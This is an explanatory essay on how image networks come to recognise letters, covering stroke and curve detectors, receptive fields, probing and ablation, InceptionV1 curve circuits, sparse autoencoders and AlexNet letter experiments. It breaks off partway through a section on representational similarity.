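# How image networks come to recognise written characters: from stroke detectors to reading

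## What does it mean for an image network to recognise a character?

An image network is an artificial neural network that takes the pixels of a picture as input and computes something about the picture, most often a label such as "dog" or "teapot". It consists of layers of units, or artificial neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. Most image networks learn from labelled photographs. In the layers nearest the pixels, they commonly develop units that respond to lines and curves. Many can also tell letters apart or read words, some because people trained them on text and some without any such training. Since letters consist of lines and curves, the ability to recognise them might grow out of the ability to detect lines and curves. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "recognising a character" means, since the phrase covers several abilities that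 a network can have separately.

### From pixels to reading

A printed b and a printed d each have a vertical stem and a round bowl. A stroke detector is a unit that responds to a line or curve of a given orientation, whether or not it is part of a letter, so a detector for vertical lines responds to both stems alike. Where the bowl is an open half-circle, it bulges to the right in b and to the left in d, and a detector for right-bulging curves can tell the letters apart. But some typefaces draw the bowl as a full circle, and then the two letters have identical strokes and differ only in their arrangement, with the stem to the left of the circle in b and to the right of it in d.

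A network must also get the arrangement right in more than one typeface, because the letter b appears in thousands of fonts and in handwriting, at any size and anywhere in the picture. A character recogniser is a unit, a group of units or a readout (a calculation that turns the activity of units into an answer) that responds to b in all these cases but not to d. Capitals make this harder, because B has two bowls and b has one. In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) retrained networks that had learned to name objects so that they could name written words as well. The networks correctly named about 88 per cent of the French test words, which varied in case, font, position and size.

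Recognising a word also depends on the order of its letters. FORM and FROM, a pair that Agrawal and Dehaene use, contain the same four letters, so even perfect character recognisers could not tell them apart if they registered only which letters were present. The network also has to register order, perhaps with detectors for letter pairs (OR against RO) or for a letter's ordinal position, counted from the beginning or end of the word. The ordered letters then have to match a known word, and the word has to connect to a meaning. A network can do the first of these without the second. The retrained networks assigned each input one of 1,000 word labels, but nothing in the training tied a label to the thing that the word refers to.

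The network in *Deep generative learning of location-invariant visual word recognition* (Di Bono and Zorzi, 2013) received already identified letters instead of pixels. Its input was a row of seven positions, each with 26 on/off inputs, one per letter, so a three-letter string turned on three of 182 inputs. The network therefore didn't have to handle strokes, fonts or sizes, only letter order and word identity at five possible locations.

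These steps are requirements of reading, and a network need not have a separate layer for each. It could meet several at once, for instance by matching the whole shape of a familiar letter without first finding its strokes.

### How the two main kinds of network process an image

A convolutional layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's numbers, or weights, and adds up the products. Suppose ink counts as 1 and paper as 0, and take a 3 × 3 filter whose rows are all −1, 2, −1. A vertical line through the middle column gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. A horizontal line through the middle row gives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does solid black. A vertical line one pixel to the left of the middle gives −3, which most modern networks set to zero. This filter is a stroke detector for thin vertical lines.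 Its response at one position is one unit, and the part of the image that can affect that unit is the unit's receptive field.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a digit-reading network small enough to follow in numbers. Its input measures 32 × 32 pixels. The first layer has six filters, each with 5 × 5 weights and one added constant. Each filter keeps the same weights at every position, so the layer's 4,704 units need only 156 weights and constants in total. A pooling layer then averages each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring units, which halves the resolution. Many later networks keep the largest value in the block instead, so the vertical line in the example above can move by a pixel within the block and the pooled response stays at 6. In LeNet-5's next convolutional layer, units take input from several pooled maps,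 so they can respond to combinations of features. Receptive fields widen from 5 pixels across in the first layer to 14 after the second convolution and 32, the whole image, after the third.

A unit in the second convolutional layer could separate b from d if it had positive weights for a vertical line in the left part of its receptive field and for a right-bulging curve in the right part. LeCun and colleagues argue that a seven can be identified from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. They think only the approximate positions of these features relative to each other matter, and that using exact positions would do more harm than good because they vary from one handwritten seven to the next. But too much pooling discards even the approximate positions, and the network can then detect a stem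 and a bowl without being able to tell whether the letter is b or d.

A vision transformer instead begins by cutting the image into squares, often of 16 × 16 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels yields 196 squares. A learned linear map turns each square into a vector, its patch token, and the network adds a code for the square's position in the grid. Many vision transformers also have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches into a summary of the image. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy selected information from some tokens to others. For token *i*, a head computes a set of weights *a*<sub>ij</sub>, one for every token *j*, all positive and summing to 1. It then outputs the sum over *j* of *a*<sub>ij</sub>*Vx*<sub>j</sub>, where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of token *j* and the matrix *V* determines which part of it the head copies.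 The weights depend on the content of the tokens, so the same head may copy from different places in different images. A small network then processes each token separately.

The layer adds these results to the token's existing vector rather than overwriting it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each step takes *x* to *x* + *r*(*x*), a form that transformers share with some convolutional networks. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gives this form for ResNet-50, which classifies photographs.

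For characters, the practical difference is that a convolutional network can relate distant strokes only after several layers, while an attention head in the first layer of a transformer can already connect opposite corners of the image. A small b may fit inside a single patch, but the stem and bowl of a large one spread over several, so the transformer has to combine information from different tokens before it can tell the letter from a d.

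### Local and distributed codes

A network can represent a letter with a local code or a distributed code. In a local code, each letter has its own unit, which responds only to that letter. In a distributed code, many units together identify a letter, and each unit helps represent many letters. Suppose that three units respond to O, C and Q with the following average strengths, and that each response can be up to 2 above or below its average, depending on the font.

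| | O | C | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Unit 3 | 5 | 2 | 8 |

None of the three units reliably detects any one letter. A response of 6.5 from unit 1 could come from an O or a C, and a response of 3.5 could come from a C or a Q. Together, though, the three units always identify the letter. If the score for O is unit 1 minus unit 2, the score for C is unit 2 minus unit 3, and the score for Q is unit 3 minus unit 1, then the correct letter's score averages 6 and never falls below 2, while the wrong letters' scores average −3 and never rise above 1. Someone who searched this network unit by unit for an O detector would find no reliable one, even though the network can distinguish O from the other letters.

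Designers can choose the code at a network's output, and they have used both local and distributed codes there. LeCun and colleagues gave LeNet-5 a distributed one. Each character had a target pattern over 84 units, which formed a stylised 7 × 12 picture of the character, so that capital O, small o and zero had similar patterns and a later program could use context to resolve confusion between them. They also argued that local codes behave badly beyond a few dozen classes, since each unit must then stay off almost all the time. Inside the network, the code results from training rather than from a designer's choice.

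A sparse autoencoder can separate such codes into features. It is a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature can be a single unit or a direction across many units, such as "unit 1 minus unit 2". Researchers then look at the images that activate each feature. The method needs no letter labels, but it does not by itself show that the network uses these features.

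### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest way to study a trained network is to measure selectivity, by presenting many images and recording which units respond to which. Agrawal and Dehaene used this method to look for word-selective units, which respond more to written words than to other images such as faces or objects. They found between 40 and 100 in the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on words. The networks trained only on objects had about four on average, even though they had no outputs for naming words. So a network can have word-selective units without being able to identify any words. Selectivity also depends on which images are compared. A unit that responds more to the letter O than to faces and chairs may respond just as strongly to wheels, but this would go unnoticed if no wheels were shown.

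In decoding, a researcher examines a whole layer at once. Alain and Bengio define a linear probe as a classifier of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the list of activations in the layer and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researcher fits *W* and *b* to predict, say, the letter, without changing the network. If the probe predicts well on new images, the layer contains information about the letter in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The scores in the O, C and Q example are weighted sums of this kind.

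A probe can fail on a layer that contains the information it is looking for. On photographs, Alain and Bengio found that a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for a probe on the last block of ResNet-50. The pixels contain at least as much information about the image as the layers computed from them, but the deeper layers put it into a form the probe can use more easily. A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. When they attached probes to a network with random weights, the error on handwritten digits fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across its layers. A good probe result therefore needs to be compared with the result from an untrained network.

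Even a result that clearly comes from training does not settle whether the network uses what it learned. Di Bono and Zorzi trained their network only to reconstruct its input, without word labels. A linear classifier on its deepest layer still named the word correctly in 99.4 per cent of cases, wherever the word stood, while classifiers on the lower layers often confused strings with the same letters in a different order. The two also report single units tuned to words. These results are decent evidence that layers can come to separate FORM from FROM without instruction. But the experimenters supplied the classifier and its word labels, and the network had no task of its own in which it could have used the distinction.

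Finding out what a network uses requires interfering with it. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component and testing what the network can no longer do. The three-unit example shows that how a component is neutralised can matter as much as which component is chosen. If unit 1 is set to zero and the highest score wins, a typical O scores −2 for O and 5 for Q, so the network answers Q, while it still gets C and Q right. This result alone would misleadingly suggest that unit 1 is the O unit after all. If unit 1 is instead fixed at its average response of 5, the typical O scores 3 for O and 0 for Q, and the network gets all three letters right, though by a thinner margin. Zero did more damage because it is a normal response of unit 1 to a Q, so it gave the network false information about the letter. Even when an ablation changes nothing, the component may still have been in use, because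 other units may carry enough of the same information to make up for the loss.

### Where the idea of a hierarchy came from

The idea that a network should pass from strokes to characters came from neuroscience. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, extended the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of vision in the brain, in which cells at higher stages respond to more complicated features over larger areas. His network alternates two kinds of cell. S-cells respond to a feature at one place, and a C-cell responds if any S-cell in a small neighbourhood does. These operations are essentially what are now called convolution and pooling. Fukushima explains that the network recognises "A" by assembling its parts. Cells in the first stage respond to the pointed top and other fragments of the letter, and a cell in the second stage responds only if the fragments are in roughly the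 right configuration and there are no stray line ends. The network learned without labels. After Fukushima had presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, every digit activated exactly one cell of the last layer, at any position, and no cell responded to two digits, so the code was strictly local. The method also worked with all ten digits, but only if he adjusted the parameters carefully.

Nine years later, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) kept the alternation of local features and lower resolution in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, but their network learned its filters from labelled digits. In the group's previous system, people had designed the first filters by hand. The new network learned by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributes to the error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. It misread 5 per cent of 2,007 test digits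 from real envelopes, slightly better than the previous system. The group's conference paper of the same year, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, names supervised learning as the notable difference from the neocognitron. LeNet-5 followed in 1998 and went into commercial machines for reading bank cheques.

Much less is known about what the inner units of these networks responded to than about how well the networks performed. Fukushima gave his S-cells weak orientation preferences before any learning, so the neocognitron is poor evidence that stroke detectors arise by themselves, and he warned that the detectors he drew for "A" were only an example. The 1989 journal paper by LeCun and colleagues has one sentence on the matter, which compares some of the learned filters to known feature detectors. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that units with local receptive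 fields "can extract" edges, endpoints and corners, but they were giving a reason for the design, not measuring what LeNet-5 had learned. High accuracy on digits doesn't show that a network learned stroke detectors either. If digits can already be decoded with 98 per cent accuracy from the output of random filters, a network can classify them well even when its first-layer filters have little to do with strokes. By 2020 the view that each unit builds its feature out of simpler ones had met with open scepticism. The online journal Distill acknowledged this when it launched a series of articles to test the view, unit by unit, on a photograph classifier with around 10,000 units.

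## How does a convolutional network detect lines and curves?

The photograph classifier in the Distill series was InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers published in 2014. It learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with the speculative claim that people can understand both the features inside such a network and its circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them.

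Most researchers accepted that first layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted that deeper layers contain units for anything as specific as an ear. Curves made a good test case because they lie between the two in complexity. They are also easy to draw, and the units that respond to them are close enough to the pixels for someone to trace every connection back to the image. Training rewarded InceptionV1 for labelling objects correctly, not for finding curves, so any curve detectors in it presumably formed because they helped, directly or indirectly, with labelling.

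### From edges to curves

The first five layers are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b (3a and 3b for short). Together they have 1,056 filters, which the researchers sorted into their own families of similar features. The researchers studied some filters for months and others for a few minutes.

Most filters in conv2d0 respond either to a contrast between two colours or to an edge of a certain orientation. The edge filters are Gabor filters, small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim. They usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other. Suppose a filter gives 5 for an edge that is dark on the left and −5 for an edge that is dark on the right. Its negative gives −5 and 5. The network then sets negative values to zero, so one filter gives 5 and the other 0, whichever side is dark.

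So units in conv2d1 can add the pair's outputs and get 5 in both cases. The group calls these units complex Gabors. They respond to an edge of a given orientation regardless of which side is dark, and tolerate small shifts in its position. Black print on white paper and white print on black paper should therefore already produce similar activity two layers into the network.

Shape detectors first appear in conv2d2, whose filters combine a 3 × 3 grid of neighbouring positions. About a quarter of its units respond best to a single, longer line. Others respond to tiny curves, to corners or to lines that spread apart, and one responds to a very small circle. The curves consist of short straight edges, each tilted slightly differently from the one in the next cell.

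This layer has two kinds of curve unit. One kind responds to several nested arcs, and the group thinks these units help later detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. The other responds to a line with short lines standing out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Both kinds also respond weakly to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which the group calls an echo. For example, a unit that detects the shape of a closing bracket also responds a little to an opening bracket.

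Simple curve detectors appear in layer 3a, still with echoes. The layer also has small circle detectors, which draw on the early curves and the tiny circle unit, and triangle detectors, which draw on lines. The name "triangle detector" is a little misleading, because later layers often seem to use these and other angle units to detect several edges at once, or as one cue among many for a convex outline.

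The ten curve detectors in layer 3b respond to curves at different orientations and no longer show the echoes. The layer also has units that detect larger circles, spirals, S-shapes and sharp bumps. Others detect the boundaries of objects by combining several cues, such as a change in colour or from fine to coarse texture.

### When does a whole letter fit?

A unit can respond to a letter as a whole only if the letter fits inside its receptive field. The width of the receptive field follows from two numbers for each layer, the filter width *k* and the stride *s*, which is the number of positions the filter moves at each step. If *r* is the width of the receptive field in pixels and *j* is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units, then

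*r*<sub>new</sub> = *r*<sub>old</sub> + (*k* − 1) × *j*<sub>old</sub>

*j*<sub>new</sub> = *s* × *j*<sub>old</sub>

and both start at 1 for the pixels themselves. Pooling layers count in the same way as convolutions.

InceptionV1 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Its first filters are 7 pixels wide and move 2 pixels at a time, so *r* = 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 and *j* = 2. A pooling layer of width 3 and stride 2 brings *r* to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 and *j* to 4. The conv2d1 filters are only 1 position wide, so *r* and *j* stay the same. The conv2d2 filters are 3 wide and bring *r* to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. A second pooling layer, with the same width and stride as the first, brings *r* to 19 + 2 × 4 = 27 and *j* to 8.

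From 3a onwards, each layer has several parallel branches with filters of different widths. Along the widest branch, which has 5 × 5 filters, the receptive field grows to 27 + 4 × 8 = 59 in 3a and 59 + 4 × 8 = 91 in 3b. After one more pooling layer, it reaches 171 in 4a.

| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Distance between units (pixels) | Largest letter certain to fit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
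| conv2d0 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| conv2d1 | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| conv2d2 | 19 | 4 | 16 |
| 3a | 59 | 8 | 52 |
| 3b | 91 | 8 | 84 |
| 4a | 171 | 16 | 156 |

The values in the last column are smaller than the receptive fields because a letter can start at any pixel, but receptive fields start only at every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth pixel. In 3b, a letter can start up to 7 pixels after the start of the nearest receptive field, which leaves 91 − 7 = 84 pixels for the letter.

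The first layer that can cover a whole letter depends on the letter's size. A letter on a distant shop sign may be 16 pixels high, which conv2d2 can cover, but a letter of 80 pixels does not fit until 3b, and one of 150 pixels does not fit until 4a. The receptive field sizes of these layers are upper limits, because units in the narrower branches cover less. Within a receptive field, a pixel near the centre usually has more influence than one in the corner, because it reaches the unit by many routes through the filters instead of only one.

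A letter can fit in a curve detector's receptive field without the detector responding to it. According to Olah and colleagues, the curve detectors in 3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. A full circle of that size is 120 pixels across, too large for their receptive fields, but a quarter of it spans about 85 pixels and just fits. The receptive field of a 3b curve detector could therefore contain a complete 80-pixel letter b, but the detector responds best to one side of a much larger O. The bowl of a 16-pixel b has a radius of only a few pixels. If any units in these layers detect it as a curve, they are more likely to be the tiny curve detectors in conv2d2.

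### Do the curve detectors detect curves?

The group tested one of the ten detectors in 3b most closely, because some of the tests took a lot of manual work. They call it 3b:379, after its layer and filter number. Their simplest test was feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step to maximise a unit's response. This produced curves every time, even when the researchers also set the program to produce varied images. Since the program adds only what makes the unit more active, the test shows that the unit responds to curves themselves, not to something that often accompanies them in photographs. But the test covers only the strongest responses, so the unit could also respond weakly to something else.

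To see how units ordinarily respond, the group ran the network on ImageNet photographs. Before the network sets negative values to zero, the value of 3b:379 averages about −200 and is positive in only about 11 per cent of cases. Positive values become exponentially rarer as they get larger. Many of the photographs with the largest values show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have mistaken the unit for a clock detector.

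One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the unit had responded to them. He drew equal numbers from each level of activation and used four labels:

- *curve*, for a curve at about the right orientation that crossed most of the image;
- *imperfect curve*, for one that was too flat, slightly turned or broken by an angle;
- *opposing curve*, for one turned by more than 45 degrees from the unit's best orientation;
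- *unrelated*, for an image without a curve.

The labels matched the activations well. High values went with curves, middling values with imperfect curves, and the most negative values with opposing curves. High values are so rare that they hardly show up in a plot of how often each value occurs, so the group weighted each value by its size. A value of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases then counts as much as a value of 10 that occurs once in twenty, since both contribute 0.5 to the average. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the weighted total.

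That leaves 45 per cent for images in which the labeller saw no suitable curve. The group attributed this to labelling errors and noisy images, and gave some evidence. The value of a unit in 3b is close to a weighted sum of the activity in 3a, so the researchers could calculate each 3a unit's contribution and draw an image of the contributions. Many of the "unrelated" photographs contained faint curves that the labeller had missed. He had looked at curves for so long that he was seeing afterimages and no longer trusted his eyes.

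This explanation is plausible, but the drawings can't show whether it is correct. The units in 3a that feed 3b:379 are mostly early curve and line detectors, so a drawing of their contributions is likely to look curved even if the photograph contains only a faint accidental alignment.

The labels also don't establish how many curves the unit misses. When the group extrapolated from the sample to all of ImageNet, most curves seemed to fall where the unit responded weakly or not at all. But cases with no response are so common that a few wrong labels among them would greatly inflate the estimated number of missed curves, so the group did not publish a miss rate. The hand labels are therefore good evidence that a strong response means a curve, but poor evidence that the unit reliably responds to curves, which a character recogniser built on these units would also need.

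Drawn images avoid the problem because the researcher knows what each one contains. The group drew curves of every orientation and many radii and recorded the response to each. The most effective curves raised the response of 3b:379 to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over photographs. Such a value would almost never occur in a bell-shaped distribution, but the unit's responses have a much longer tail, and clean, isolated curves are rare in photographs. The result mainly shows that a bare line drawing can excite the unit far more than nearly any photograph does. Printed letters resemble such drawings more than most objects do, so they may well excite these units strongly, although the group drew curves and angles, not letters.

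The unit responded whether or not the shapes were filled in or coloured. It responded to curves with a wide range of radii but a narrow range of orientations, which widened for tighter curves. This is expected because a tight arc turns through more directions within the receptive field than a shallow one, so it is more likely to contain a stretch at the right orientation.

The researchers used drawn angles to test whether the unit responds to any shape with the right tilt. An angle excited it somewhat when one arm lay along the preferred curve, and most when both arms did. As they rounded off the corner in steps, the strongest response rose with each step. A corner is therefore only a partial match for the preferred curve. These units would probably respond more weakly to the bowl of a b in a typeface with squared-off letters than in one with round letters.

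Each of the ten detectors also responds to a different range of orientations. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response weakened and its neighbour's grew stronger. But the drawn curves revealed two large gaps and some smaller ones, where none of the ten responded well. This is partly because 3b also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations and fill some of the gaps.

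When the researchers changed the orientation or curvature in the same drawings by an amount that a person would barely notice, the response sometimes jumped by several standard deviations. They called the curve detectors fragile and found similar behaviour in edge units as early as conv2d1. The overall pattern of responses is still clear, so this doesn't refute the claim that the units detect curves, but a later unit can't depend much on the exact value of a single curve detector. A recogniser for the letter C that did so might fail when a font changed the curve slightly. It would do better to combine several curve detectors at neighbouring positions and orientations.

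### The circuit behind a curve detector

The experiments so far look only at the detector's inputs and outputs. The weights show how the network computes one from the other. Each early curve detector in 3a connects to each late one in 3b through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the early detector is active at a given position, it excites the late one if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

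When both detectors have the same orientation, Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. At each point along its preferred curve, the late detector is excited by early detectors for a smaller curve that is tangent to the large one there. If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where the two curves align better. If the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. Line detectors also contribute.

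The negative weights would explain how the echoes disappear between 3a and 3b. Suppose the early detector for a closing bracket responds with 10 to a closing bracket and with an echo of 3 to an opening one, and the early detector for an opening bracket does the reverse. A late detector that subtracts the second response from the first gets 10 − 3 = 7 for a closing bracket and 3 − 10 = −7 for an opening one, and the network sets the negative result to zero. These numbers are invented, and the real circuit sums over many positions. In typefaces where the bowls of b and d are open half-circles, this subtraction would help the network tell the two letters apart.

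*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the ten curve detectors as approximately rotated copies of one another. Rotating the image by a tenth of a full circle shifts the pattern of activity by one detector. The weights show the same symmetry, since the curve of positive weights turns with the detector's preferred orientation. InceptionV1 learned this symmetry during training. A convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position by design, but it has to learn each rotated version separately. Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half of the units to exist in 16 rotated copies. By their own account, its accuracy was abysmal because they had made no effort to tune it, but its third block still developed curve detectors much like those in 3b.

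If this account of the weights is right, following it should produce a curve detector, and the group tried this. Olah's slides for a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small computer program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, from edges up to curve detectors. No training was involved, and the researcher who chose the weights did so without looking at those of InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then compared the hand-built detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves and report that the responses approximately agreed across a range of radii and orientations.

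The replica has around 50,000 weights, so it is unlikely to match the original by luck. The match is strong evidence that edges, lines and early curves, combined along tangents, are enough to detect drawn curves. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because the replica did not handle colours and textures as the original does. Because the replica only approximates the original, it also can't show that the rest of the original does nothing. Olah and colleagues did not understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors. They also note that the 5 × 5 grids are a simplification, made by multiplying two successive sets of weights and ignoring a step between them that sets negative values to zero.

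### Mixed units and missing orientations

Unlike 3b:379, some units respond to several unrelated things. One unit deeper in the network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and concede that they seriously limit the method. A single weight connecting two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations. The group suspects that networks spread features over many units to store more features than they have units, and calls this superposition. In one layer, they found a unit that detected cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spread the car feature over several units that mainly detected dogs.

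This is a distributed code like the one for the letters O, C and Q, and the gaps between the ten curve detectors might be another case. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, which approximate the activity *x* of a layer at one image position as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>i</sub>

where *b* is a constant, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature *i* across the units, and *f*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any one position. Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the five early layers, on activity at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. For 3b she used only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

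She then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some of the new features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations that no single unit had covered. The autoencoder also split one of the double curve detectors into one feature for each of its two orientations and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a fault of the method. When she increased the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, the strongest response of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose, which is consistent with her suspicion. The result also shows that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. She describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic count.

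There is another way to understand the gaps. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous structure, a "curve manifold". Orientation has no natural steps, and a network could represent it with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, which trace a circle as the curve turns through the angle θ. A unit with the preferred angle φ can then compute

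cos(θ − φ) = cos θ cos φ + sin θ sin φ

as a weighted sum of the two numbers. If it subtracts a threshold of 0.8 and sets negative results to zero, it responds only to curves within about 37 degrees of φ, with a peak of 0.2. Ten such units, spaced 36 degrees apart, cover the full circle. If one of them is missing, a curve in the middle of the gap produces a response of only 0.009 in each neighbour. The two underlying numbers would still give its orientation exactly.

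This picture is simplified. Fel and colleagues also report components that vary more quickly with the angle, which would allow more sharply tuned responses. On their view, Gorton's new features might be further points on a circle that the network represents as a whole, and whether one counts ten detectors or twenty would depend on how finely one divides the circle.

Fel and colleagues look for such structures with an autoencoder that switches groups of directions on and off together instead of one at a time. They tested it on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and other known shapes. It recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the variation in each shape, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder broke the shapes into fragments and recovered about 53 per cent. The data fit the assumptions of their method, so the comparison favours it, and the test can't show that InceptionV1 is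 organised the same way. But the result is a good reason not to treat every feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder as a separate part of the network.

Both results make it more likely that the layer represents curves at all orientations, including those in the gaps. They provide less evidence about what the network does with those curves.

### What the network uses the curves for

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues describe a circuit that combines curve detectors to detect circles. A circle detector has positive weights from curve detectors of every orientation, each at the matching position around a centre, so it responds when the curves form a ring. If the curves face the other way, the same arrangement detects curves that bend away from a centre. The pattern recurs at different sizes, with curve detectors in conv2d2 feeding small circle detectors in 3a, and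 those in 3b feeding large ones in 4a.

A circle detector is the closest thing to a letter detector in these circuits, since many typefaces draw O as a circle. But it detects the shape rather than the character, so it should respond to a plate or a wheel of the right size as well as to an O, and nothing in the circuit would make it respond to an O in a narrow or angular typeface.

Olah and colleagues also name spirals and three-dimensional curvature as uses of the curve detectors, and both are steps towards recognising objects. The group concluded that one unit in layer 4a detects a circle tilted in space. At first it looks like another detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The group also concluded that 4a is roughly where the network moves from abstract shapes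 to objects.

Even the curve detectors show signs of being adapted to photographs. They respond more strongly when short lines stand out from the curve at right angles, an effect the group calls combing. This may be because curves in photographs often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. It could equally be a by-product of how the earlier edge detectors work, and the group did not favour any one explanation.

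Researchers would need an ablation to find out how much the network's classifications depend on these connections. In an example Olah gives from a deeper layer, the group removed a unit that responds to right-facing animal heads with the neck attached, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. For a comparable test with letters, researchers would remove a set of curve detectors and measure whether the network confuses b with d, or C with L, more often than after losing other units. InceptionV1 has no outputs for letters, so they would first have to add a readout that classifies them.

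It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to other networks. Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in every substantial vision network they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. It also covers only the detectors themselves, and a similar detector in another network may have a different circuit behind it or feed different later units.

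Most of InceptionV1 also remained unexplained. By Olah's count in 2020, the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 units quite well, with coverage of around 80 per cent in the early layers. Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed understanding the network at a larger scale as future work. The thousands of unexplained units could include some that respond to text. Agrawal and Dehaene found a few word-selective units in networks trained on objects, which makes this a real possibility, but such units could rely on curve detectors, on the fine, regular texture of print, or on both, and their response to words does not show which.

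## Can a network trained only on objects tell letters apart?

A few word-selective units do not show whether an object-trained network can tell b from d across fonts. Janini, Hamblin and colleagues (2022) tested this in *General object-based features account for letter perception*, using AlexNet, an older and simpler network than InceptionV1. AlexNet's first five layers are convolutional. Every unit in layers 6 and 7 receives input from the whole previous layer, and an eighth layer produces the object labels.

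The group mainly wanted to know whether people recognise letters with specialised letter features or with the features they use for objects in general. They used two copies of AlexNet to represent these possibilities. One had learned the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet. The other started from random weights and learned only the 26 letters. The letter network's images came from 2,344 fonts and 1,000 handwritten examples of each letter, and the group kept a fifth of them for testing. During training, they varied the size, position, tilt and colours of the letters and added noise. The letter network named 95.2 per cent of its test letters correctly.

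### Separating pairs of letters

The object-trained network has no outputs for letters, so the group fitted linear classifiers to its activity. Each classifier had to tell two letters apart, and the group tested it on fonts and sizes it had not seen. Average accuracy was between 95 and 97 per cent in layers 3 to 7.

Layers 6 and 7 have 4,096 units each. With that many inputs, a linear classifier can separate almost any small set of pictures without finding anything the b's have in common. Testing on unseen fonts matters because such a classifier would fail on them.

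But chance is 50 per cent for a pair, and choosing between two letters is much easier than naming one out of 26, where chance is about 4 per cent. If the network named a letter by comparing it with each of the other 25, at 96 per cent accuracy per pair it would get one comparison wrong on average (25 × 0.04 = 1). If the errors were independent, it would get all 25 right in only 0.96<sup>25</sup>, or about 36 per cent, of cases. This isn't an estimate of the network's accuracy, because real errors probably cluster on similar letters and a classifier trained on all 26 letters at once might do much better, but it shows that a high pairwise score is weak evidence of accurate naming. The average can also hide hard pairs. If 26 of the 325 pairs were at chance and the rest perfect, it would still be 96 per cent.

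### Which letters look alike to the network?

Two networks can both separate all the letters and still represent them differently. To compare them, the group used representational dissimilarity matrices, which list how far apart each pair of items is in a layer's activity. Suppose that two units respond to o with strengths of 6 and 2, to c with 6 and 5, and to x with 2 and 5. The straight-line distances between the letters are then:

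| | o | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| x | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose also that people find o and c the most similar pair, then c and x, then o and x. The network has the same order. A second network might have a distance of 6 between o and c, 4 between c and x, and 5 between o and x. It separates the three letters just as well, but it treats o and c as the least similar pair. The group measured such agreement with Spearman's rank correlation,

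ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks (the formula assumes that there are no ties). The first network gets ρ = 1. For the second, the rank differences are 2, −1 and −1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

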